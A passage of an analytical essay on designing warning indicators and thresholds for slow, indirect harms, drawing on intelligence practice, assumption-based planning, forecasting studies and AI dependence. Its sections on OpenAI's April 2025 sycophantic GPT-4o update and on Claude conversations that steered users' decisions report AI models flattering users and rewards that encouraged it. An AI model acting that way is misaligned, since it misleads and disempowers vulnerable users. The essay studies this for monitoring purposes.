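| The coating damages kidneys | New cases of kidney disease a year per 100,000 people under 40 | 20 | 25 | The national disease registry | Doctors investigate what the patients ate, drank and took |

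An early sign needs to be put in a form that different people can check before it becomes an indicator. A planner might expect to see reviewers cutting corners, but two people could visit the same office and disagree about whether this was happening. They could both check the share of approvals made without a two-year test.

Like the total number of moths, the number of new applications would be a poor indicator, because it would rise even if the regulator coped. The share of approvals granted without a long test would be a better one, because it would stay low if the regulator coped. The backlog is in between, since a long queue can last for years without anyone lowering standards.

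The planner should record the baseline before the change begins. If laboratories start counting unidentified compounds only after the coatings go on sale, polluted water will look normal. A change in equipment can also shift the baseline. A laboratory that buys a better instrument will find more compounds in the same water, so it should keep some old samples and retest them on the new one.

The threshold depends on how much the number usually varies. If the count of unidentified compounds has moved between 2 and 6 over the past ten years, a threshold of 5 will produce frequent false alarms, but the count will rarely reach 8 by chance. It is best to set the threshold in advance, because people who have already seen a worrying number can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

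Whoever monitors an indicator should have no reason to want a clean result. In the table, auditors count the missing tests because, if the regulator counted them, it would be reporting on its own shortcuts.

### Indicator lists in intelligence

US analysts began to compile indicator lists during the crises of the late 1940s, particularly the Soviet blockade of Berlin, according to Cynthia Grabo in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for about thirty years, defines an indication as a symptom or suggestion of what may happen.

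Analysts make these lists because they expect a country preparing for war to take certain steps first. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened version of a textbook Grabo wrote in the 1970s, explains how analysts identify these steps. They use logic and long precedent, since any army has to move supplies before it attacks. They also study the country's military doctrine and how it behaved in its last real crisis. They then make each item as specific as they can, so "mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen separate actions.

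A planner can adapt all of this to the chemicals scenario. Any regulator with too many applications has to delay them, hire people or do less work on each. The planner can read this regulator's rules to learn when it may waive a test, and its records to learn what it did the last time applications surged.

Unlike an enemy's war preparations, an indirect harm that nobody intends doesn't need to be hidden, which makes the planner's job easier. But an enemy who masses troops has usually decided to use them, and Grabo considers a large build-up one of the best signs of intent. A harm that develops through many people's ordinary choices involves no such decision, so the planner may never get a signal as clear as a troop build-up.

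In Grabo's experience, even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and intelligence services observe only a fraction of those. If a list has 100 items, perhaps 20 will occur and analysts will see five. A war may therefore be approaching even when analysts see no sign of the other 95. Each crisis also brings developments that nobody had put on the list.

Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but they mostly gave this up. The time between preparation and invasion varied widely. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting near the border since early May, while in Hungary in 1956 the Soviet Union completed its preparations in a few days. The order of steps in a causal chain is likewise a poor guide to how much time remains at each step.

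Grabo warns that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Somebody has to judge what the items mean together. She recommends a chronology for this, a dated record of everything that might be relevant, including rumours and oddities. Analysts enter each event under the date it happened, not the date they heard about it, so reports that arrived months apart can turn out to describe things that began in the same week. If the regulator changed its testing rules and three manufacturers cancelled their laboratory contracts, both in March, a chronology would show the two facts side by side.

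A good warning can still fail if nobody acts on it. Chinese forces first appeared in Korea in late October 1950. On 15 November a committee of US intelligence agencies reached a judgment that Grabo considers substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. The offensive came on 26 November and nearly destroyed the American and allied forces, because nobody had ordered them to halt their advance or prepare defences. Grabo also recalls someone at a meeting pointing out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you".

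*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures, and Korea shows why. The analysts detected the threat and passed on a warning, but the commanders did not respond. The last column of the table is meant to address this problem. If the ministry has agreed beforehand what it will do when the backlog reaches 100, the official who reports the number doesn't also have to convince anyone that it matters.

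### Signposts for a plan's assumptions

Grabo's analysts started from a threat. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, starts from an organisation's own plan. His method, which he developed at RAND, has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Find the ones that plausible events could break.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show that an assumption is becoming less safe.
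4. Define shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

A food ministry's plans might assume that every new packaging material has passed a two-year test. A backlog could break this assumption, but so could a court ruling or a trade deal that admits materials approved abroad. If the ministry regularly checks what share of the packaging in shops has passed the test, it will notice the failure whatever the cause. The method's main advantage for unforeseen harms is that planners can notice a failed assumption without having imagined every way it could fail.

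Shell's planners used signposts in the 1980s when the company was considering an expensive platform for North Sea gas. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. The planners asked what would have to happen before the countries abandoned that limit, and concluded that the Soviet Union would first have to loosen its control of the economy. They listed politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser, the planners had a sign that the change might be coming.

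Few signposts are so clear. US Army planners who used the method looked for one event that would show the army no longer had a leading part in keeping world peace, but they couldn't find one. A single United Nations mission would be weak evidence that the UN was taking over that role, and even several might not settle it. In such cases the planner has to decide in advance how many events of a given kind will count as a signal.

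The method also helps the planner decide what to do before any alarm, by comparing how much notice a signpost would give with how long the response takes. Suppose the backlog gives the regulator a year's notice, but training a reviewer takes three years. The regulator should then start training people now. If it can suspend approvals within a day, that step can safely wait for the alarm. A register of which foods use which coating is a hedge that has to exist beforehand, because nobody could compile it during a recall.

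But planners can monitor only the assumptions they have noticed, and the hardest to notice are those they have never had reason to doubt. A ministry that has always had safe drinking water may not list it as an assumption. Dewar's method reduces the effort of imagining causes but still requires someone to imagine what could fail.

### Conditional trees

Neither Grabo's lists nor Dewar's signposts give a planner a way to rank indicators when she can follow only a few. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to rank them numerically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

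A conditional tree is a diagram of events, with a figure at each branch for how much that event would change the probability of the final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues built theirs in stages:

1. They interviewed 21 experts, mostly people who worked on AI risk, and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of prediction. Each gave a probability for extinction, then named events that would greatly change it. An event had to be at least 10% likely.
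2. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite tests for yes or no.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick answers to help choose the questions worth more time.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the selected questions. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts each answered some of the same questions.

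The question writers did something similar to turning a scenario's links into indicators. One worry, raised in an interview, was that AI systems might take control of people's lives through administration. In the finished question, one test is whether AI systems in a country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The writers also looked for ways a question could come out "yes" for the wrong reason, and adjusted thresholds that made "yes" or "no" almost certain.

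The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change her estimate. A question about an event that would raise her estimate tenfold has little value if the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. They expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible, so a score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all her uncertainty.

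The superforecasters' scores for some of the questions, with the average factor by which a "yes" would multiply their estimate, were as follows:

| Question | Score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | 23.2 |
| AI systems restrict many people's money, votes, movement or other access by 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 |
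| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 |
| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises dramatically, by 2050 | 0.26% | 1.0 |

The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

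The comparison sets a low bar, as McCaslin and colleagues partly acknowledge, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to find good indicators of extinction. But it does show that popular questions are a poor source of indicators. Questions about whether a language model would win at chess or whether AI would make films scored close to zero.

The scores are fragile for other reasons. With only eight forecasters, one person can decide a ranking. The question about restricted access came second largely because one superforecaster gave it a score of 25%. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about which questions mattered. The experts gave their highest score, nearly 15%, to the question of whether anyone will have built a capable, aligned AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave it only 0.37%. The experts had started with an average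 estimate of 16.8% for the probability of extinction, and the superforecasters with 0.25%.

More fundamentally, the method measures what would change forecasters' minds, and there is little evidence that people can forecast well over decades or accurately judge how one event would affect the chance of another. Several forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted each other. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the four most informative questions to the public, so more people can add forecasts before the first questions resolve in 2030.

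Charity, corruption and autocracy scored low because neither group thought these signs of failing institutions revealed much about extinction. But they would have been among the most obvious things to watch if the final question had been whether AI's effects would leave society badly governed. An indicator's value depends on the outcome in question, so a planner can't apply a ranking made for extinction to indirect harms such as loneliness or loss of purpose. She could use the same procedure, preferably in a shorter form, since 24 interviews and 75 questions are a lot of work for one outcome.

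### How much one alarm should change a planner's mind

Suppose a planner estimates a 2% chance that a harmful coating is getting into drinking water. The count of unidentified compounds crosses its threshold in 70% of cases where this is happening and in 10% of cases where it isn't. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Imagine 1,000 countries in the same position. Twenty have the problem, and the alarm goes off in 14 of them. The other 980 do not, but the alarm goes off in 98 of those. So of 112 alarms, 14 are true:

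14 / (14 + 98) = 12.5%

The harm is about six times as likely after the alarm as it was before, but seven out of eight such alarms are still false. The harm was unlikely to begin with, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones.

Now suppose a second indicator with the same error rates also goes off. This would happen in 70% of the 14 true cases and 10% of the 98 false ones, which is 9.8 in each group, so the probability is now 50%.

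Working with odds is quicker. The planner divides 70% by 10% to get a ratio of 7, and each alarm multiplies the odds by 7, from 2:98 to 14:98 and then to 98:98.

This works only if the indicators are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two counts from the same laboratory wouldn't be independent, since a new instrument could raise both. If the second alarm only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 12.5%. If, among cases where the first alarm had gone off, the second went off in 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, the probability would rise only to about 18%. A planner therefore learns more from indicators at different links of the chain, with different people collecting the data, than from several versions of the same indicator.

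The conditional trees study illustrates how hard it is to judge whether questions are independent. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four leading questions. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, yet the multiplier for the question about a million deaths alone was 23.2. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers averaged the answers, and from two forecasters who had raised their starting estimates. Even so, multiplying separate figures together is not a reliable way to get a combined estimate.

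A water count that stays below its threshold is also evidence, though weaker. It lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.7%. In a related point, Grabo says reports that all is normal are usually right because things are normal about 95% of the time, not because anyone has good information.

Raising the threshold makes each alarm stronger evidence of harm. If a threshold of 12 compounds instead of 8 cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% and the true alarm rate from 70% to 40%, a single alarm would mean a 29% chance of harm, but the planner would miss six in ten harmful cases.

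The accuracy assumed for these invented indicators is also optimistic. On McCaslin and colleagues' scale, an indicator with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would score about 20% here, roughly three times the superforecasters' highest average score. Real indicators of slow social harms will probably be weaker, in which case a single alarm should change a planner's mind less.

### When an alarm justifies action

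Whether 12.5% is high enough to act on depends on what the action costs. The usual rule compares the cost of acting, C, with the loss that acting would prevent if the harm is real, L. With a probability p, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose testing the unidentified compounds would cost $2 million and recalling the coatings would cost $16 million. Either would prevent $40 million of harm if the danger is real.

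| Action | Probability needed | No alarm (2%) | One alarm (12.5%) | Two alarms (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the compounds | 2 / 40 = 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recall the coatings | 16 / 40 = 40% | No | No | Yes |

A watch item can therefore have several thresholds, which trigger cheap, reversible responses first. This also makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If every alarm led to a recall, seven out of eight recalls would be expensive mistakes, and manufacturers would soon have good reason to ignore later alarms.

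L includes only the loss that people can still prevent. If the second alarm comes so late that a recall would save only $20 million, the probability needed to justify the recall rises to 80%, and two alarms are no longer enough.

The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. A $1 billion programme that would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%, so a planner who already thinks the chance is 2% shouldn't wait for an alarm. But anyone can justify almost any programme by imagining a large enough loss, and for harms without precedent, both the probability p and the loss L are guesses. In such cases the rule is most useful for showing which guess the decision depends on.

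### Why more indicators bring more false alarms

The more indicators a team follows, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose it follows 20, none of the harms is developing, and each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. If false alarms are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the team has about a 64% chance of at least one that year. If it checks every indicator four times a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, this rises to about 98%.

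The team could make each indicator stricter. To bring the overall chance of a false alarm down to 10%, each indicator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, and thresholds that strict would miss many real harms. The team could also arrange the 20 indicators in ten pairs, one for each scenario, and respond strongly only when both indicators in a pair go off. The chance of a false double alarm in a year would then be about 2.5%. Pairing would also miss real cases, because two indicators that each catch 70% of them will both go off in only 49%. The sensible compromise is to treat a single alarm as a reason to look more closely and save strong responses for pairs.

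The team should also write down its pairs of indicators in advance. The chance that at least two of the 20 indicators give false alarms in a given year is about 26%, and people can usually invent a story that connects two alarms after the fact.

### How examples can help with unlisted harms

The indicators described so far track the scenarios they came from. A planner who starts from a few illustrative scenarios also needs to know whether these indicators will help her notice other risks.

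Suppose that a team follows three scenarios that together cover 30% of the total danger. Their indicators catch 70% of the harms in those scenarios. They also catch 20% of unlisted harms, because some of these happen to move the same numbers. For example, imported packaging that no regulator ever saw would still leave strange compounds in the water. The total caught is

(0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 + 0.14 = 35%

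Two-fifths of what the team catches was never on its list. This is the main argument for monitoring scenarios even though they are only examples.

The team could catch more by moving its indicators further along the causal chain, towards effects that many causes share. The regulator's backlog reflects one kind of problem. Kidney disease in people under 40 could come from the coating, a food additive, a contaminated medicine or something nobody has considered. Such indicators might catch slightly fewer of the listed harms, because some would be hard to see among the ordinary variation in disease, but far more of the unlisted ones:

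| | Share of the danger | Caught by indicators specific to a scenario | Caught by indicators of shared effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harms | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Unlisted harms | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| All harms | 100% | 35% | 53% |

With these figures, the specific indicators would catch more overall only if the scenarios covered more than three-quarters of the danger. Few teams could claim that much coverage, given how much people tend to underestimate what their lists omit.

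A team can roughly estimate what share of unlisted harms its indicators would catch by asking outsiders to write ten scenarios without seeing its list, then checking how many would have moved at least one indicator past its threshold. Nobody can measure this share directly, and the estimate will probably be too high because the outsiders can write only about harms they can imagine.

Like a hospital's death rate, indicators of shared effects give a later warning and less information about the cause. By the time kidney disease rises, people may have been eating from the packaging for years. Suppose an early, specific warning allows people to prevent 80% of the damage, and a late, general one only 50%. The indicators of shared effects would then lose their advantage, because they would prevent 0.53 × 0.5 = 26.5% of all the damage, while the specific indicators would prevent 0.35 × 0.8 = 28%.

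Watching shared effects is therefore most useful for slow, reversible harms. If a harm is permanent by the time it shows up in the disease registry, the team needs early indicators, even if they cover only the scenarios the team has thought of.

A team with the resources to use both sets should do so. If the two sets missed harms independently, together they would catch about 68% of them. If they tended to catch the same harms, the figure could be as low as 56%. The sets also work well in sequence. When kidney disease rises for no known reason, doctors can start with records of which substances skipped their tests and which compounds turned up in the water.

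## Three watch items worked through: biology, dependence on AI, human purpose

Amodei's three examples differ greatly in how measurable they are. For dependence on AI, there are company estimates, hospital records and a randomised trial. In biology, planners can count the experiments and products that would have to precede the harm. For human purpose, there are decades of surveys, but their designers didn't have AI in mind.

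### Advances in biology

The harm that Amodei fears, in which smarter people are also less stable or hungrier for power, could become widespread in four steps:

1. AI helps researchers find a way to raise intelligence, such as a drug, gene editing or better selection of embryos.
2. Clinics sell it before anyone has followed the first users for long.
3. Parents with doubts buy it anyway, because other people's children are getting it.
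4. Changes in temperament appear years later, after many people have had the treatment. If doctors edited embryos, those people can pass the edit on to their own children.

The early signs would be commercial, so a planner could track how many clinics offer enhancement to healthy people, what they charge and which countries allow it. Laboratory progress is harder to judge because companies and enthusiasts claim much more than researchers have measured.

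| Field | What researchers have measured | What people claim or hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing embryos for intelligence | Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average | The start-up Heliospect Genomics advertised a gain of more than six points, the Guardian reported in 2024 |
| Editing embryos | He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, but he was trying to protect them from HIV, not make them smarter | The start-up Preventive said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely |
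| Longer life | Harrison and colleagues found in 2009 that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by 9% in males and 14% in females | In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that people might live to 150 |
| Whole brain emulation (running a mind as software) | Researchers mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain in 2024 and of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 2025 | Digital copies of human minds |

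The measured results are far from the harm. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and a wiring map doesn't show how the connections change as an animal learns. And Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

The strongest evidence of speed comes from medicine. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported designing, in about six months, a gene-editing treatment for one baby with a rare liver disease. The treatment changed cells in his liver, so he can't pass the edit on to his children. The time from diagnosis to a custom treatment would be a good indicator of how fast biology is moving, but it would also fall if everything were going well, so it should be paired with an indicator of use outside medicine.

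Thresholds should be low where a change is permanent. A single confirmed birth of a child whose genes were edited for enhancement, not to prevent disease, could start an international review. A health ministry might act on embryo selection when 1% of its country's IVF births come from embryos chosen for predicted intelligence. A longevity drug allows more time to respond, because people who take it still age one year at a time. Pension officials could begin a review when a large trial shows that one drug delays several unrelated diseases.

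Temperament is the largest gap in the data. Fertility registers generally count treatments and births, not the traits parents selected for, and nobody seems to be systematically tracking how the children's personalities develop. Trials of cognitive-enhancing drugs measure memory and attention. They could cheaply add a standard questionnaire on emotional stability, but hunger for power would be hard to score, because someone with healthy ambition might give the same answers.

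### Dependence on AI and the sycophancy failure of April 2025

Dependence could develop through ordinary business decisions:

1. A company trains its chatbot partly on what users like.
2. Users like agreement, so the chatbot becomes more agreeable.
3. Some users bring it more of their problems and spend less time with other people.
4. They come to rely on it to tell them what is true or what to do.
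5. Some become isolated or deluded, or stop running their own lives.

The first two steps have already happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

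OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some responses over others. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. But in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team can know about every change and still miss a harm that they cause in combination.

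Before the release, OpenAI checked several things:

- Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide.
- A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests required before a model's release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

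OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, so it wasn't an unknown unknown. Some were also researching emotional reliance, but nobody had made sycophancy a watch item with an indicator and a threshold. The signal they did use, users' approval, was misleading because it can rise when a model flatters them.

Staff noticed the problem within two days. They changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began to restore the old version on Monday. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold a model back over testers' doubts even when users rated it well. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The new tests address sudden flattery better than slow dependence, which a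 few days of testing would not reveal.

Later models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and claims to have cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds in GPT-5, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Researchers in New York and London found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o. By then people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

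### How many users show signs of trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed three kinds of warning sign. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Digital Trends now reports more than 900 million, so more than a billion people may well use some chatbot. The last column applies OpenAI's rates to one billion users.

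| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up could count the same person more than once. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a billion people chosen at random would include more than three million who had it before they ever used a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the figure for psychosis doesn't distinguish delusions associated with AI from ordinary psychosis.

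Some of them may have neither. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect such rare conversations. Suppose five users in 10,000 have symptoms, and the detection system catches four of them but also flags three of the other 9,995. It would flag seven in 10,000, which is OpenAI's 0.07%, and three of the seven would be false alarms.

OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable, which is a serious problem for a watch item. If next year's figure is 0.1%, users may be in more distress or the system may be better at detecting it. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the old and new systems on the same sample of conversations.

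Hospital records provide evidence from outside the company. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had become worse with chatbot use. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

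The convergence that Bergson and colleagues report between their 0.013% and OpenAI's estimates means little. Their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users (0.07%) and of messages (0.01%) in current use. The hospital figure is also probably too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answer.

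People who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them have also sent reports to a support group called the Human Line Project. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, and four described a suicide.

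In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic update could explain this timing, as could ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI enabled that April. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and the group began collecting reports in August 2025, when people would have easily remembered events from the previous few months. Because the reports came from people who chose to write in, Morrin and colleagues call their results "preliminary signal detection" and do not estimate how common the harm is. They add that no surveillance data existed.

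### Whether chatbots cause the harm

*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused them. Two case reports show how hard it can be to separate the causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations, she also had a fever and hadn't slept for a week. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, drugs were another cause of the patient's psychosis.

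Distress can also lead people to chatbots. The same case report cites a survey in which over a third of UK adults had used one for mental health support. If unhappy people are more likely to use chatbots, users will show more distress than non-users even if the chatbots help them.

A randomised trial can separate these explanations, because the researchers decide who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

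At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The largest difference was a coefficient of −0.11 for dependence, scored from 1 to 5. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. A scenario writer would probably have guessed that the warm voice and intimate subjects were the dangerous features.

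More worryingly, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

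Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused either change. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for under 28, whereas the median person in Morrin and colleagues' reports had been using a chatbot for a year. The trial is decent evidence that a month of light use does little harm to most people, but it provides little evidence about the heavy users who cause the concern.

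Companies could run a better test with a method they already use. When OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small number of users, it compared groups with different models. A company could randomly assign people to an old or a new model and, for six months, follow those who agreed to it, to see whether the new model made them more attached or more isolated. It would have to stop early if one group began to do badly.

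### People who let an AI decide

Amodei calls people "puppeted" if an AI watches and directs them at every moment. The closest evidence of this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Amodei's company, Anthropic, where two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked.

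They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Asking for advice doesn't count in itself, and neither does losing a skill, as when a driver relies on GPS. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

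| What Sharma and colleagues measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In some conversations, Claude came close to directing users like puppets. Users asked for complete romantic messages, and Claude wrote them, emojis included, and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Some sent the messages and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for ordinary decisions, or asked whether to shower or eat first.

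Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. At that volume, about 18,000 a day would show signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures assume that people use other chatbots as they use Claude, which is doubtful. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so a chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher overall rate.

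The trend is upward but hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed more personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, users may have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

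Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not to those in which they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. A company that trained on such ratings would be rewarding the behaviour it should watch for, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

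None of this shows that anyone is living as a puppet, because each rating covers a single conversation and Amodei's scenario is about a person's whole life. Someone who asks Claude for one breakup message and someone who asks it about every message for a year could produce conversations with the same rating. In almost all of these cases, the user also has to ask for help. A useful early sign of the scenario would be the number of people who let an AI listen all day and prompt them without being asked.

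### Rules on companion services

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are children. From July 2027, operators in California must also report how often they referred users to crisis services.

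China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as that date approached. A December 2025 draft went further on measurement than the American laws, because providers would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. They would also have to step in when they found signs of addiction and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

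The reminders don't fit the evidence very well. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the chatbot longer had worse outcomes, but even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after two or three hours would hardly ever have appeared. Rules that cover only companion apps could also miss most of the problem. ChatGPT featured in 68% of Morrin and colleagues' reports, compared with 8% for Character.AI and under 1% for Replika, two of the best-known companion services. Those shares partly reflect how many more people use ChatGPT, but the number of users also affects how many people are at risk.

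### Possible thresholds for dependence

A planner could assemble a watch item from the existing figures. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Step | Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot becomes more agreeable | Share of replies that endorse a false belief, in a fixed set of test conversations | Companies publish no common figure | Higher than for the model it replaces | The company delays the release |
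| Users become attached | Share of weekly users with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% (OpenAI) | 0.3% for two quarters, by the same method | Outside auditors examine a sample |
| Users hand over decisions | Share of conversations with signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.036% for two quarters, by the same method | The company changes how it trains the model |
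| Patients reach hospital | New cases in which chatbot use made psychosis worse | About one a month at one medical centre (Bergson and colleagues) | 45 a quarter across ten such centres | The health ministry investigates |

The last threshold depends on ten hospitals because one has too few cases. Bergson and colleagues found 24 cases in the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, or about three a quarter. If cases arise independently, a threshold of eight at one hospital would produce a false alarm in only about 1% of quarters, but if the true rate doubled to six a quarter, the hospital would reach that threshold only about one time in four. At the same rates, ten hospitals would average 30 cases a quarter, or 60 after a doubling. A threshold of 45 would have a false-alarm rate below 1% and would catch the doubling about 98% of the time.

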